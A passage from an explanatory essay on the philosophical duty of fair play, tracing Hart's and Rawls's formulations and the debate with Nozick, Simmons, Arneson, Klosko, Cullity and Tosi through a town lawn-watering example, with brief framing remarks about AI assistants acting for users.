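# The duty of fair play toward people and AI agents who already restrain themselves

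## What is the duty of fair play?

In moral and political philosophy, the duty of fair play is the duty to do one's part in a shared practice because one benefits from other people doing theirs. A person owes this duty to those other people. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle in 1955, and the American philosopher John Rawls gave the duty its name and developed it in works of 1958, 1964 and 1971. Such a practice is called a scheme, in which many people each bear a burden or limit their conduct and so produce a benefit that they share. Examples include tax systems, trade unions and tenants' efforts to improve their apartment building. The duty matters for AI because many people now have an assistant, an AI system that advises them or acts for them, which can take advantage of other people's restraint on its user's behalf.

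### A town that does not water its lawns

A town of 1,000 households agrees at a town meeting that nobody will water a lawn in the evening, to keep the water pressure up. Pressure falls only if more than 500 households water, so when 950 comply and the other 50 water anyway, everybody's shower still works. This case is adapted from A. John Simmons's *The Principle of Fair Play* (1979), in which a community has a similar ban even though half its members could water without lowering the pressure. The household numbers were added for illustration.

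Good water pressure in the evening is a public good in this town, meaning that once it exists, it is available to everyone, whether or not they helped to produce it. Nobody can pipe it only to the 950. Clean air, street lighting and lighthouses are the standard examples. Definitions vary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists eight features that different writers have included. Two of them matter here and don't always occur together. One is that it is hard to shut anyone out, and the other is that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. Clean air has both features. Fish in the sea have only the first, because a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others. In the town, up to 500 sprinklers can run without lowering the pressure for others, but each additional sprinkler leaves less for everyone else.

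The 50 households are free riding because they take the benefit of the scheme without doing their part in it. They have the same water pressure as their neighbours and greener lawns. A household can free ride only if others hold back. If all 1,000 households watered, the pressure would collapse, but none of them would be a free rider.

Some schemes require people to contribute something, such as money, work or military service. Others require restraint, which means not doing something one would gain by doing, as when factories limit their pollution or households leave their sprinklers off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these "resource contribution" and "constraint" cases; plainer names are schemes of contribution and schemes of restraint. The logic is much the same in both, but restraint is easier to overlook. A tax payment leaves a record, but on any given evening a household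 that leaves its sprinkler off to comply looks the same as one that didn't want to water.

Why would a household not water? Suppose it values good pressure at 10 and an evening's watering at 1. What it ends up with depends on how many of the other 999 households are watering:

| Other households watering | It holds back | It waters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 499 | 10 | 11 |
| exactly 500 | 10 | 1 |
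| 501 to 999 | 0 | 1 |

The number of other households watering can be anything from 0 to 999, and in every case but one, the household does better by watering. Its own sprinkler doesn't change whether the pressure holds, and it gains a watered lawn. The exception is when exactly 500 others are watering, because this household's sprinkler is then the 501st, and it loses 10 to gain 1. Watering is still the better choice if the household thinks the chance of that is under one in ten, and with about 50 others watering, the chance is far lower. But if every household follows this reasoning, they all water, and each ends up with 1 when it could have had 10.

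Because of that single exception, the town is not strictly in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. A free rider problem does not have to meet that condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out with the example of policing. When millions of people pay for a police force, one person gains by keeping their money. If there were no police force, the same person might do well to join a few neighbours on patrol. A free rider problem requires only that, as things actually stand, each person gives up more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution.

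David Hume wrote in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each sees that the project ends if he fails to do his part, but that a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. In 1916 the economist Vilfredo Pareto made the same point about restraint. Everyone gains if everyone refrains from some act, but if one person does it anyway, the community loses very little and that person gains far more than their own share of the loss. Hume and Pareto were explaining conduct, and neither passage gives the thousandth person a reason to help with the meadow, which the principle of fair play is meant to give.

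### Hart's and Rawls's formulations

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad's article "On the Function of False Hypotheses in Ethics", published in the same year as Pareto's book, contains an early trace of the principle. The false hypothesis is the question "what if everybody did that?", asked about an act that not everybody is going to do. Simmons credits Broad only with alluding to the principle. Hart first stated it concisely in the 1955 paper "Are There Any Natural Rights?".

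Hart called it "mutuality of restrictions". When people carry on a joint enterprise according to rules that limit their liberty, those who have submitted to the limits when their turn came "have a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited". Hart did not use the phrase "fair play", but he did say that the claim on the other person's freedom is justified because it is fair. In the town, the 950 have submitted and the 50 have benefited, so the 950 have a right to have the 50 turn off their sprinklers.

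Hart started from an equal right of all people to be free, which raises the question of how anyone could acquire a claim over what a neighbour does with a garden hose. *Hart on Natural Rights*, a set of class notes from Pomona College, explains his answer. A promise gives one person control over another's freedom, and this is consistent with equal freedom because the promiser gave the freedom up voluntarily. Under mutual restrictions, by contrast, the 950 have less freedom in the evening than the 50 do, and the duty to comply makes everyone's freedom equal again. This is why, in Hart's view, the duty can bind a person who never volunteered for it.

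Rawls took the idea over from Hart, with acknowledgement, and called it the duty of fair play in Rawls's *Justice as Fairness* (1958). The fullest statement came in a 1964 essay, "Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play". It has five conditions, and the town meets four of them fairly clearly:

- The scheme is mutually beneficial and just. Every household in the town enjoys the pressure and every household gives up the same thing. (Hart had no condition about justice, and whether there should be one is in dispute.)
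- The advantages come only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates. The town fails this one, since the pressure would hold with only 500 households complying.
- Cooperation requires some sacrifice from each person, or at least some limit on their liberty. Here it is a drier lawn.
- The benefits are free up to a point. A person who knows that nearly all the others will carry on can share in the gain without doing anything for it, as the 50 households do.
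- The person has accepted the benefits. Hart had asked only that the person benefit, and the gap between accepting a benefit and merely receiving it has produced the longest argument about the principle. For now, suppose that the households want the pressure and are glad to have it.

Someone who meets these conditions has a duty to do their part and not to "take advantage of the free benefits by not cooperating".

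Simmons devised the water-pressure case as an objection to Rawls's requirement that nearly everyone cooperate. A ban that binds every household when half would do is inefficient, and a better-designed scheme might let households take turns. But while the ban is in place and the others are keeping to it, Simmons thinks a member is clearly no more justified in watering than if a few sprinklers would bring the pressure down. Free riding is more dangerous to a scheme that needs nearly everyone, and may be worse for that reason, but the danger is a separate complaint from the unfairness. This seems right, because Rawls's condition covers only the schemes that free riders can most easily wreck, and it is hard to see why only those should give their members a claim on each other. If Simmons is right, the duty still holds in the town even though 450 more households could water tonight without anyone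 noticing.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls restated the idea as the "principle of fairness". It requires a person to do their part, as an institution's rules define it, if two conditions are met. First, the institution must be just, which for Rawls means that it satisfies two principles, which roughly require equal basic liberties for all and limits on social and economic inequality. Second, the person must have voluntarily accepted the arrangement's benefits or used its opportunities to further their own interests. *Political obligation* (2014), an entry in the Cambridge Rawls Lexicon, also cites a shorter formula from Rawls's book, that people should not profit from "the cooperative labors of others" without contributing a fair share themselves.

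The 1971 wording restores the rules that Hart required and the 1964 definition left out. Simmons sees no good reason to insist on them, since an enterprise might divide its burdens fairly without rules set beforehand. Suppose the town had never held a meeting, but people had noticed the low water pressure and begun, street by street, to leave their sprinklers off. A household that kept its sprinklers on would be taking advantage of its neighbours in much the same way, although it would be harder to say exactly what its part was.

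Rawls admitted in 1958 that calling this duty "fair play" stretches ordinary usage a little. In everyday speech, unfair play is usually subtler than breaking a rule, such as using a loophole, relying on unusual circumstances in which nobody can enforce the rule, or insisting that others follow it to the letter when it no longer serves its purpose. A household that waters at one minute to six, or classes the grass by the fence as a flower bed, breaks no rule but still isn't playing fair. The philosophical duty also covers the plainer case of people who knowingly take the benefits of a practice and then refuse to do their part. Rawls's examples were the tax-dodger and the worker who enjoys union wages without paying dues, whom union members already called a "free rider".

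According to *Justice as Fairness*, a person generally cannot escape the duty by denying that the practice is just only when their own turn comes. Someone who rejects a practice should say so in advance, as far as possible, and avoid its benefits. The duty is prima facie, meaning that something weightier can override it. If the grass catches fire at eight in the evening, for example, the household may turn on the sprinkler.

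### To whom a household owes it

A household that waters breaches a duty of fair play to the households that hold back, not to the water company or the council, though the company may send warnings and the council may issue fines. Hart wrote that the rules of an enterprise may give officials the authority to enforce them, but that the moral obligation to obey is "due to the cooperating members of the society", who hold the matching right. Two things follow that Hart did not spell out. An official who decides not to enforce the rules does not release anyone from the duty, because the right belongs to the cooperating members. And since those members are people who have themselves submitted to the rules, the 50 free riders have no complaint of this kind against one another.

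For Rawls, accepting the duty of fair play is part of recognising the other participants as persons with interests like one's own, and not only a way of returning a favour. People who did not accept it at all would treat one another as "complicated objects involved in a complicated activity".

The duty of fair play differs from the duty to keep a promise, though both are owed to particular people and the town's agreement looks rather like a promise. A household that moved in a year after the meeting voted for nothing and signed nothing. It knows about the ban and benefits from the water pressure, but waters anyway. It has broken no promise, yet its neighbours still have something to complain about. Rawls held that the duty requires no deliberate act such as a promise or a contract, and that knowingly taking part in a fair practice and accepting its benefits is enough. The duty doesn't require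 consent either, in the sense of agreeing to let an authority direct one's conduct, since the household never gave the town meeting that power.

Rawls went further in 1971 and tried to explain the duty to keep promises by the principle of fairness. Promising is a useful practice, and everyone who makes promises benefits when others keep theirs, so a person who breaks one is free riding. *Promises Practices and Reciprocity* (2014) objects that this account can explain why breaking a promise is wrong, but not why it wrongs the person who received the promise. If a man promises his neighbour a lift to the hospital and does not turn up, the neighbour has a grievance that other promise-keepers do not share. A duty of fair play is owed more widely, so in the town it is owed to all 950 households equally and none has a special claim.

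Gratitude is closer, because it too responds to a benefit. Rawls counts fidelity, gratitude and fair play as separate basic duties and thinks philosophers have often failed to distinguish them. Hobbes, for instance, spoke of a tacit covenant but then relied on a law of gratitude, when the duty of fair play would have supported his argument better. Gratitude and fair play require different things. A household could show gratitude to its neighbours by thanking them or baking for the whole street, but if it goes on watering in the evening, it has still not done its part.

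The duty not to harm others helps least with the case of the 50 households. Their watering lowers nobody's water pressure, and if watering were wrong only because of the damage it does, it would not be wrong until the 501st sprinkler came on. Whether conduct that harms nobody can be unfair is a separate dispute. In any case, the two duties depend differently on other people's behaviour. One must not poison the reservoir even if everyone else is doing it, but a household has no duty of fair play to refrain from evening watering in a town where nobody has ever refrained.

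### The obligation to obey the law

Hart and Rawls wanted to explain why citizens have a moral obligation to obey the law. The traditional answer was consent, but as Simmons notes, hardly anyone has consented to the state they live under. Fair play seemed to explain the obligation without assuming consent. On this account, the state provides security and order, which depend on most people obeying most of the time, so a citizen who enjoys them while breaking the law takes advantage of those who obey. According to *Rawls, Fair Play and Legal Obligation* (2011), Rawls argued in 1964 that when citizens ought to obey the law, it is because fair play requires it, and that legal obligation needs no separate principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* groups this account with those based on consent and gratitude, since all three treat the obligation as a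 return for what the state provides. Other theories base the obligation on something else, such as a duty to maintain just legal systems.

The Jesuit theologian John Courtney Murray, in *The Problem of Mr. Rawls's Problem*, doubted that the principle could establish an obligation. He thought that it might be good to keep the rules of a society one has chosen to live in, but that this did not make it an obligation. He also doubted that social order needs everybody's fair play. Following Aquinas, he thought a virtuous minority would be enough, with just and coercive laws to restrain the rest. "But if it is not necessary that everybody should play fair, why should I?" he asked. The same question arises in the town, where 500 compliant households would be enough and there are 950. A defender of fair play has to answer that the duty rests on what the others have already given up and on the free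 rider's benefiting from that sacrifice, not on the scheme's need for one more cooperator.

Rawls did abandon the political use of the principle in 1971, for a different reason. The principle of fairness requires that people accept benefits voluntarily, but citizens cannot avoid the benefits of the state without undue hardship. The police, for example, keep the streets safe even for residents who would rather do without them. It is therefore doubtful that most citizens have accepted these benefits voluntarily. Rawls kept the principle for obligations that people take on voluntarily and based the ordinary citizen's duty to obey on a natural duty to support just institutions, which holds regardless of what anyone has accepted.

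## Can it bind someone who never asked for the benefit?

Suppose one family in the town doesn't want good evening water pressure. It voted against the ban on evening watering, and everyone in it showers in the morning, but its evening pressure stays high anyway. On Hart's wording, the family owes its part as soon as it benefits. On Rawls's, it must first have accepted the benefit, and it is hard to say whether living in a house with taps counts as accepting water pressure. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought that neither benefiting nor accepting was enough without consent.

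### Nozick's broadcasts and books

The question mattered to Nozick because he held that a group has no rights beyond those its members already had individually. If benefiting people were enough to put them under an enforceable obligation, a group could acquire a new right over an outsider merely by starting a scheme that benefited that person, and a government would not need unanimous consent.

Nozick's best-known case on this question concerns a neighbourhood with a public-address system. Some residents find the equipment, decide to entertain everybody with it, and post a list that gives each adult one day to play records, read out news and tell funny stories. One resident, who has 364 neighbours, enjoys some of this and sometimes opens a window to listen. After 138 days on which everyone has taken their turn, this resident's day arrives. Nozick thinks the resident need not take it. A year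 of other people's broadcasts may be worth less to the resident than one free day, and the resident may have known that all along. Nozick means the case to show that a person can benefit from other people's sacrifices and still lose by joining in.

An obvious amendment would bind people only when their benefit exceeds the cost of their share. Nozick wants at least that much, and he reads the condition strictly, so the resident would have to prefer a year of broadcasts to any other use of the day, such as hiking. He still objects to the amended principle. The resident might barely come out ahead while the neighbours treasure the programmes, yet have to do as much work as they do. Or the resident might be refusing to help in order to press for different programmes, such as, in Nozick's example, readings from the Talmud instead of philosophy.

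Nozick uses another case to challenge the idea that people who do not want to pay can always decline the benefit. The resident could have kept the window shut, but when neighbours take turns sweeping the street, anyone who walks down it benefits. Nozick asks whether people who don't care much about clean streets must "imagine dirt" as they walk, so as not to free ride.

In the simplest case, which involves no cooperative scheme, someone gives a person a book and then grabs money from them to pay for it. In the version that later writers discuss, the giver throws books into people's houses. Nozick concludes that nobody may "just act so as to give people benefits and then demand (or seize) payment", and that a group may not do so either. This conclusion includes two claims, that the recipient owes nothing and that nobody may force them to pay. Nozick argues separately that obligations do not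 always carry a right of enforcement, so a defender of fair play could in principle accept that nobody may enforce the duty and still hold that it exists.

### Simmons: only accepted benefits bind

Simmons agrees with Nozick about the resident and the books, but denies that either case counts against the principle. Part of the problem with the broadcasts is how much the resident is asked to do. If people owe in proportion to what they get, the resident might owe an hour at the microphone and the enthusiasts a day and a half each, and it is less clear that an hour would be too much to ask. But Simmons's main reply is that the resident is an innocent bystander around whom other people have built a scheme. Hart and Rawls cannot have meant to bind everyone who happens to benefit from a scheme. If a cooperative scheme raises someone's income and they start sending their relatives expensive presents,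 the relatives owe the scheme nothing.

So the principle covers only participants. Simmons raises a dilemma for this restriction on Nozick's behalf. If people become participants by agreeing to take part, their obligation comes from the agreement, and the principle of fair play adds nothing.

Simmons answers with the case of Jones. The water in Jones's neighbourhood has turned yellow and tastes unpleasant, and a meeting votes to dig a public well. Jones says he wants nothing to do with it. The others dig the well, pay for it and maintain it. Jones grows envious, and every night he takes some water home from the well, knowing that nobody will miss it. He never consented to anything, but he went out of his way to get the benefit. By accepting it he became a participant, and most people would say that he now owes his share.

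Much therefore depends on what counts as accepting a benefit, which Simmons defines with a two-part test. A person accepts a benefit if they either tried to get it and succeeded, or took it willingly and knowingly. In Simmons's example of a benefit that fails the test, a mad doctor forces an injection on a kidnapped man, and it turns out to make him stronger and cleverer. The man is better off, but it would be an abuse of language to say that he accepted the benefit.

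The test is easy to apply to "readily available" benefits, which people can avoid without inconvenience, such as water from Jones's well or a police guard that someone requests for an empty house. People must make some effort to get these, and doing so shows that they accept them. The test is much harder to apply to "open" benefits, such as ordinary police patrols or the town's water pressure, which a person cannot avoid without rearranging their life. People receive open benefits whether or not they try to get them, so they can accept them only by taking them willingly and knowingly. Simmons thinks this requires that they do not regard the benefit as forced on them, do not think it fails to be worth what they must do in return, and understand that a cooperative scheme provides it.

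Simmons admits that most people who live under a large scheme do not meet those requirements. Like Rawls in 1971, he doubts that most citizens have accepted the benefits of the state. He adds that few of them think of the rule of law or defence as the product of their fellow citizens' cooperation. He concedes that the resulting principle is much narrower than Hart or Rawls realised, and that it may be just the result Nozick wanted.

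Simmons's view also conflicts with ordinary judgments about free riding. In another of his examples, neighbours keep up the gardens and common land together. Oscar refuses to help because he likes crabgrass and scraggly bushes, so the neighbours cannot accuse him of enjoying their work. Willie loves the tidy streets but would rather have an ugly neighbourhood than give up his weekends to help. The neighbours would call Willie a free rider. Simmons thinks they would be wrong, because Willie is no different from Sam, a salesman who works in the same streets all day and enjoys them just as much, and whom nobody would expect to help.

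The comparison is good, but it may not prove as much as Simmons wants. Anyone who thinks that received benefits can bind may also excuse Willie because the deal is bad for him. In *Moral Free Riding*, Cullity (1995) also objects to Simmons's method. Simmons supports his own principle by appealing to ordinary feelings about fairness, so he can't easily dismiss those feelings when they count against it. If another principle let people refuse to pay for thrown books and still condemned the clearer free riders, Simmons would have reason to prefer it.

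### Arneson's conditions

Tosi (2015), in *The Possibility of a Fair Play Account of Legitimacy*, sorts defenders of fair play by how they answer Nozick. Voluntarists, such as Simmons, require acceptance. Non-voluntarists hold that receiving is enough for certain important goods. Richard Arneson, an American philosopher, gave a non-voluntarist version in 1982, which Cullity quotes. It has these conditions:

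- People have actually established a scheme of cooperation.
- The benefit is nonexcludable, which means that, as with the town's water pressure, it is hard to shut anyone out.
- The benefit is worth its cost to each recipient.
- The scheme divides its burdens fairly.
- The organisers cannot feasibly get people to comply voluntarily by giving contributors some private reward. If a discount on the water bill would keep the sprinklers off, for example, the town should offer the discount before it resorts to coercion.
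- The recipients either accept the benefit voluntarily or are in a position where voluntary acceptance is impossible.

When all of this holds, those who have contributed their assigned share have a right that the remaining beneficiaries contribute theirs.

The nonexcludability condition rules out a duty to pay for the books. Arneson (2011), in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, explains why it should matter. A bookseller can ask for payment before handing over a book, so if he doesn't ask, the book is a gift and he has waived any complaint about unfairness. Farmers who take turns watching for bandits at the edge of their valley can't bargain this way, because guarding the valley protects every farm in it, including that of a farmer who declines to stand guard. Arneson thinks it inappropriate to insist that this farmer must have chosen the protection, since he never had a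 choice.

Arneson also answers Nozick's other complaints. He says that a fair division of burdens will take account of anyone who gets much less than the rest, and that a scheme standing in the way of a significantly better one is harmful and binds nobody. The philosopher David Estlund also objected that people do not take advantage of others unless they take something. Arneson replies with the example of a robbery in which the till springs open and throws money into a bystander's lap. The bystander did nothing to get the money but would do wrong by keeping it. The example shows that a person can wrong others through a benefit they never sought. But unlike a farmer's night of safety, the money had an owner and can be given back.

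### Klosko's indispensable goods

The political theorist George Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, noticed that Nozick's examples all concern things of little value. Broadcasts and swept streets are what Klosko calls discretionary goods, which may be pleasant but aren't necessary. He agrees that neighbours may not force someone to help provide these, even when the benefit outweighs the burden, because there is a strong presumption that people should decide for themselves what sacrifices to make. A good that is necessary for an acceptable life overrides that presumption. Klosko calls such goods "presumptively beneficial" because everybody can be presumed to want them, and his short list includes physical security and protection from a hostile environment.

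Klosko holds that a person owes a share in producing a nonexcludable good if the good is presumptively beneficial, its benefits clearly outweigh its burdens, and the scheme distributes both fairly. He tests this on three imaginary territories. In the first, hostile neighbours threaten a massacre, so the inhabitants introduce compulsory military service. In the second, car fumes are making it hard to breathe, so the inhabitants restrict driving. In the third, a water shortage threatens the year's crop, on which everyone's livelihood depends, so the inhabitants ban lawn watering and car washing and take showers instead of baths. In each territory someone would rather carry on as usual, and Klosko thinks this person is clearly a free rider who owes their part, even though the scheme sprang up around them.

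The drought scheme and the town's ban both keep people from watering their lawns, but the first saves the food supply and the second improves the showers. Klosko's principle would therefore bind an unwilling household in the drought but probably not in the town. Klosko does allow a scheme that already provides indispensable goods to add some discretionary ones, such as road repairs, as long as the whole package remains fair and beneficial. This could justify binding the household in the town if the body that banned evening watering also ran the police and kept the drinking water safe, but not if a residents' club imposed the ban.

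Klosko's examples are persuasive, but the principle of fair play may not be the only reason. When a massacre threatens, people may have a duty to help simply because lives are at stake. Klosko replies that the obligations he describes depend on how others behave, and that the reluctant citizen owes service because enough others are serving. That dependence is characteristic of fair play, but it doesn't rule out a second duty that makes the examples feel stronger than they otherwise would.

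He also exempts anyone whose circumstances or beliefs are so unusual that the good really is of little use to them. He returned to this in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, which distinguishes when not accepting a benefit frees a person from the obligation and when it doesn't.

### Cullity's elves and fisherman

Garrett Cullity wanted a test that works for goods of any size, whether or not the providers can exclude anyone. In his Enterprising Elves case, a man moves into a newly carpeted house and leaves his shoes outside. In the morning he finds them beautifully repaired, and then a bill arrives. In the Recalcitrant Fisherman, pollution from the boats on a lake has begun to affect the catch. Every fisherman agrees to stop polluting and help with the clean-up except one, who says he never asked for a cleaner lake and will keep polluting. His boat's pollution alone may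 not harm the fish, and the clean-up makes them healthier but no more numerous, so he isn't keeping extra fish that he could have thrown back. Neither man asked for the benefit, but Cullity thinks only the fisherman is unfair in refusing to contribute.

To tell such cases apart, Cullity asks what else people would have to treat as binding, in fairness, if they treated this demand as binding, and whether practically everyone would be worse off as a result. Someone who honours the elves' bill must also honour the bill for every other unsolicited service that is worth its price. Commerce on those terms would be so inefficient that it would impoverish nearly everybody. Someone who honours the fishermen's demand must also honour other demands for fairly shared sacrifices that preserve everyone's livelihood, and people who honoured all such demands would be better off.

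The phrase "practically everyone" allows for a few people, perhaps including the elves, who would benefit from the chaos. Cullity takes it to mean either everyone or enough people that the minority could not reasonably resist the outcome that is better for the rest.

The final version of his principle has three conditions. One must be better off on balance from others' participation, even after counting the burden of one's own compliance. The demand must pass the test of generalisation. And the person refusing must not be raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme. When all three hold, refusing is unfair. Gangsters who cheat their partners in an extortion racket cannot appeal to the last condition, because they are not objecting to extortion.

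Cullity also considers what counts for and against a scheme. If the town cleans its pavements to a luxurious standard at a reasonable price, a poor resident who would have been happy with tolerable pavements is still worse off for paying, and may refuse. If the fisherman finds treasure inside a fish, it doesn't count as a benefit, because the others weren't cooperating to produce treasure. If the clean-up makes the water unsafe for his family to drink, that counts against the scheme. A scheme can also require too much restraint. Suppose a chemical is harming the fish, but they would die without moderate amounts of it. If the scheme requires everyone to stop using it, a person who refuses can reply that the fish are alive because some people didn't comply.

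One weakness is that the result depends on which demands count as similar, and Cullity uses a further judgment of fairness to decide that. He says he is not trying to define unfairness for someone who has no grasp of it. This reliance on a prior sense of fairness matters little in clear cases. Nozick's broadcasts would probably fail, even for a resident whose enjoyment outweighed the burden, because a rule that let any group of neighbours conscript the rest for its entertainments would leave most people worse off. The street-sweeping is harder to judge, because many people might gladly live under a rule that made everyone help with such small improvements.

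### Where the verdicts differ

Two more of Cullity's cases help separate the principles. In one, a passenger rides without paying on a transport system that trusts people to buy tickets. In the other, someone moves to an area where, by long-standing convention, leaving shoes outside is a request to have them mended. The newcomer doesn't know this, leaves out a pair, and refuses to pay for the repair. The last row of the table gives Cullity's verdicts, and the other rows come mostly from applying each principle to his cases.

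| Does the person owe payment or compliance? | Elves' customer | Fisherman | Fare-dodger | Newcomer with shoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simmons | No | No | Yes | No |
| Arneson's 1982 version | No | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |
| Klosko | No | Yes, if he lives by fishing | Yes | No |
| Cullity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The philosophers discussed here agree that the person the elves bill for an unrequested repair owes them nothing, but their reasons differ. Simmons would say that the person didn't accept the repair, Arneson and Klosko that the elves could have withheld it, and Cullity that honouring such bills would be ruinous.

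The fare-dodger is a problem for Arneson, because a transport company can exclude people from its trains. Arneson replies that the honour system also produces a second good, low fares, because the company doesn't have to pay inspectors, and that no rider can be excluded from this good. This seems right about the trains, but it doesn't obviously help with Cullity's other example, a person who sneaks into a private theatre, where there may be no honour system and no saving.

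The fisherman case shows where Simmons and Cullity really disagree, which is over fewer cases than the contrast between accepting and receiving suggests. Suppose an evening's watering is worth 1 to the family that showers in the morning. If good evening pressure is worth only a half to them, for the washing-up, the ban is a bad deal and both Simmons and Cullity would let them water. If the pressure is worth 2, and the family knows about the ban, agrees that the pressure is worth giving up the watering for and does not feel imposed upon, both would say the family is bound. They disagree when the family does gain but denies it, resents having had no say, or has never heard of the ban. Simmons goes by how the family sees its situation, while Cullity goes mainly by what the situation is.

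The writers also differ on whose gain matters. Cullity considers the person who refuses, while Klosko considers the community as a whole, and so its typical member. Arneson's wording requires that each recipient gain at least as much as they give up. Read literally, this would end the duty for all 1,000 households if one family gained less than it gave up, which he can hardly have intended.

Arneson holds that any moral obligation may in principle be enforced if the penalty is proportionate. Cullity claims only that refusing is unfair. If the fishermen could enforce their own complaint, everyone else with a similar complaint could do the same, and practically everyone would be worse off than if they left enforcement to the police. A coercive scheme that met his conditions, including the one on generalisation, could fairly use the enforcement methods it prescribes. Nozick's objection to seizing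 the price of a book therefore hardly affects Cullity's principle.

### Tosi's published rules and Arneson's doubts

Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, argues that much of this debate mistakenly treats fair play as a general demand to even out benefits and burdens. He thinks it works more like consent, in that accepting a scheme's benefits commits people to what its rules require, just as signing a contract commits the parties to its terms.

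Tosi's conditions are mostly Rawls's, including voluntary acceptance, though the scheme need only be reasonably just and fair. He emphasises the rules most, which must be more than a pattern in people's behaviour. Participants must recognise the rules, treat a breach as grounds for criticism, and publish them to anyone they expect to comply. Tosi suspects that merely receiving a benefit is sometimes enough, but he does not defend that view in the article.

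Tosi treats acceptance as a state of mind that needs no outward sign. A person is bound if they welcome the benefit, know the rules and gain more from the benefit than they lose by complying. Simmons's view is similar, but he excuses anyone who thinks the benefit isn't worth the burden, while Tosi leaves open whether the comparison depends on what the person thinks.

The emphasis on rules changes the verdict in some familiar cases. Tosi denies that Jones breaches a duty of fair play at the well, because the neighbourhood had no rule under which latecomers could join, though Jones may owe compensation for taking other people's property. Someone who listens to public radio for years and never donates is free riding, but this isn't a breach of fair play either, because no rule requires listeners to pay. The philosopher Jiafeng Zhu asked why people who benefit shouldn't be allowed to choose what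 they do in return, such as weeding the public park instead of leaving the sprinkler off. Tosi answers that nobody would expect that freedom under a contract.

Tosi's account explains well why people owe one specific thing, but as a result it explains less about informal restraint. If households leave their sprinklers off without any meeting, a newcomer owes them nothing of this kind until people have come to expect this restraint of one another.

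Tosi reports that by 2013 Arneson had become stricter about the schemes themselves and wanted their rules to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The town's ban fails this test, because households could take turns at watering without lowering the pressure. Tosi requires only that the rules be reasonably fair, and most real schemes could not meet a higher standard.

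In an undated talk at the Australian National University, *Patching up and tearing apart the Hart-Rawls Principle of Fairness*, Arneson suggested that if the principle creates obligations at all, it can create them even within intolerably unjust schemes. He also raised the possibility that it is not a basic moral principle but a rule of thumb that sometimes helps people do whatever has the best results, as act consequentialism requires. In that case, whether receiving a benefit creates an obligation would depend on whether people do more good by following a rule that covers received benefits.

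### Someone who has never heard of the scheme

Suppose a family moves into the town on Monday and nobody mentions the ban. On Tuesday evening the family waters the lawn and has a good shower.

Simmons argues that people can accept an open benefit only if they understand that a cooperative scheme provides it. They don't also have to realise that accepting it creates an obligation, since people can bind themselves without seeing the moral consequences. The family thinks the pressure is just how the pipes work, so it has accepted nothing and owes nothing for Tuesday. Tosi agrees, at least where the town has not publicised its rules well, because the benefit looks free to anyone who has not been told otherwise.

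Arneson disagrees, because he thinks an act can be wrong without being blameworthy. Someone who takes another person's car without permission acts wrongly even if they meant no harm. Similarly, the family that waters acts impermissibly, though perhaps it is not to blame. Cullity says much the same about the newcomer with the shoes, whom he compares to a visitor from a country where people taste food before deciding whether to buy it. If the visitor does this in a British grocer's, nobody should blame him, but the shopkeeper can still ask him to pay.

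These comparisons show that ignorance does not cancel a debt, but they are weaker evidence that the family has one. The car's owner lost the use of a car and the grocer lost some food, while the neighbours lost nothing when the family ran its sprinkler. The case for a debt must therefore rest on the family's unequal position under the rule.

The dispute mostly ends on Wednesday, when a neighbour explains the ban. If the family agrees that the water pressure is worth a dry lawn, all four would expect it to stop watering, and they would disagree only about whether it owes anything for Tuesday. Lasting ignorance is a harder problem, and it may be common among people whose AI assistants rely on schemes for them. If a family guesses there is a ban and throws away the council's letters unopened, it still hasn't taken the benefit knowingly, on a literal reading of Simmons's test. Tosi notes that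 some writers, including Arneson, think such people still have the duty when their ignorance is their own fault.

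## Which schemes create the duty, and how many people must already be cooperating?

The neighbour who explains the ban on Wednesday can point to 950 households that are keeping to it. If the town had voted for the ban but everyone had kept watering, the new family could reasonably doubt that it was taking advantage of anyone by watering too.

### When nobody is holding back

Cullity (2023), in *Participatory Moral Reasons*, imagines a beach where visitors pick up their litter. Anyone who leaves theirs behind has to explain why they won't join in on the same terms as everyone else. If nobody picks up litter and rubbish is spoiling the beach, there are no such terms, and nobody can complain of unfairness.

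*What If Everyone Did That?* (Salomon 2025) describes a similar case in which no commuters have started taking public transport to cut emissions. A person who drives a gas-guzzler to work therefore isn't depending on anyone else to limit climate change. Salomon thinks free riding is unfair because the free rider makes an exception of themselves, and someone who drives when everybody drives is not an exception.

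The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out an uncomfortable consequence of this. A group could use up a resource that all its members need, and bring disaster on itself, without any member having wronged another. Real cases are rarely that simple, because they usually take generations. If the Easter Islanders really did exhaust their island, as a popular story has it, the last generation could complain that earlier ones took more than their fair share. That complaint is about unfairness, not free riding, since the earlier generations weren't relying on the last one to hold back. People who later suffer from climate change could make the same complaint about Salomon's commuters.

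There can also be reasons to act first. Someone who picks up their litter on a filthy beach might encourage others, show disapproval of littering, or refuse to join in a bad habit. Cullity accepts these as possible reasons, but they don't come from fairness. They also depend on the circumstances, and sometimes acting alone does harm. Salomon describes a world where charities would end poverty if most well-off people gave, but so few give that the charities do more harm than good with the money. Nobody there should donate merely because it would be good if everyone did.

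Often people have begun to cooperate but may not continue. Cullity discusses a version of Rousseau's stag hunt, in which several hunters set out together after a stag and each, once out of sight, could go off and catch a hare instead. A hunter who stays while the others leave will go hungry. Cullity argues that a person has reason to join in only on the others' terms. If they will stay only as long as the rest do, a hunter owes them no more than that, and if enough of them are likely to leave, the hunt is no longer worth joining. In the town, if a household's neighbours would all start watering as soon as a few others did, the household would owe them only the same conditional restraint.

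### What counts as cooperating

For Cullity, a group performs a joint action when two conditions hold:

- Each contributor intends what they do as a contribution to the group's achieving some end.
- The group's achieving that end is not equivalent to what any individual achieves.

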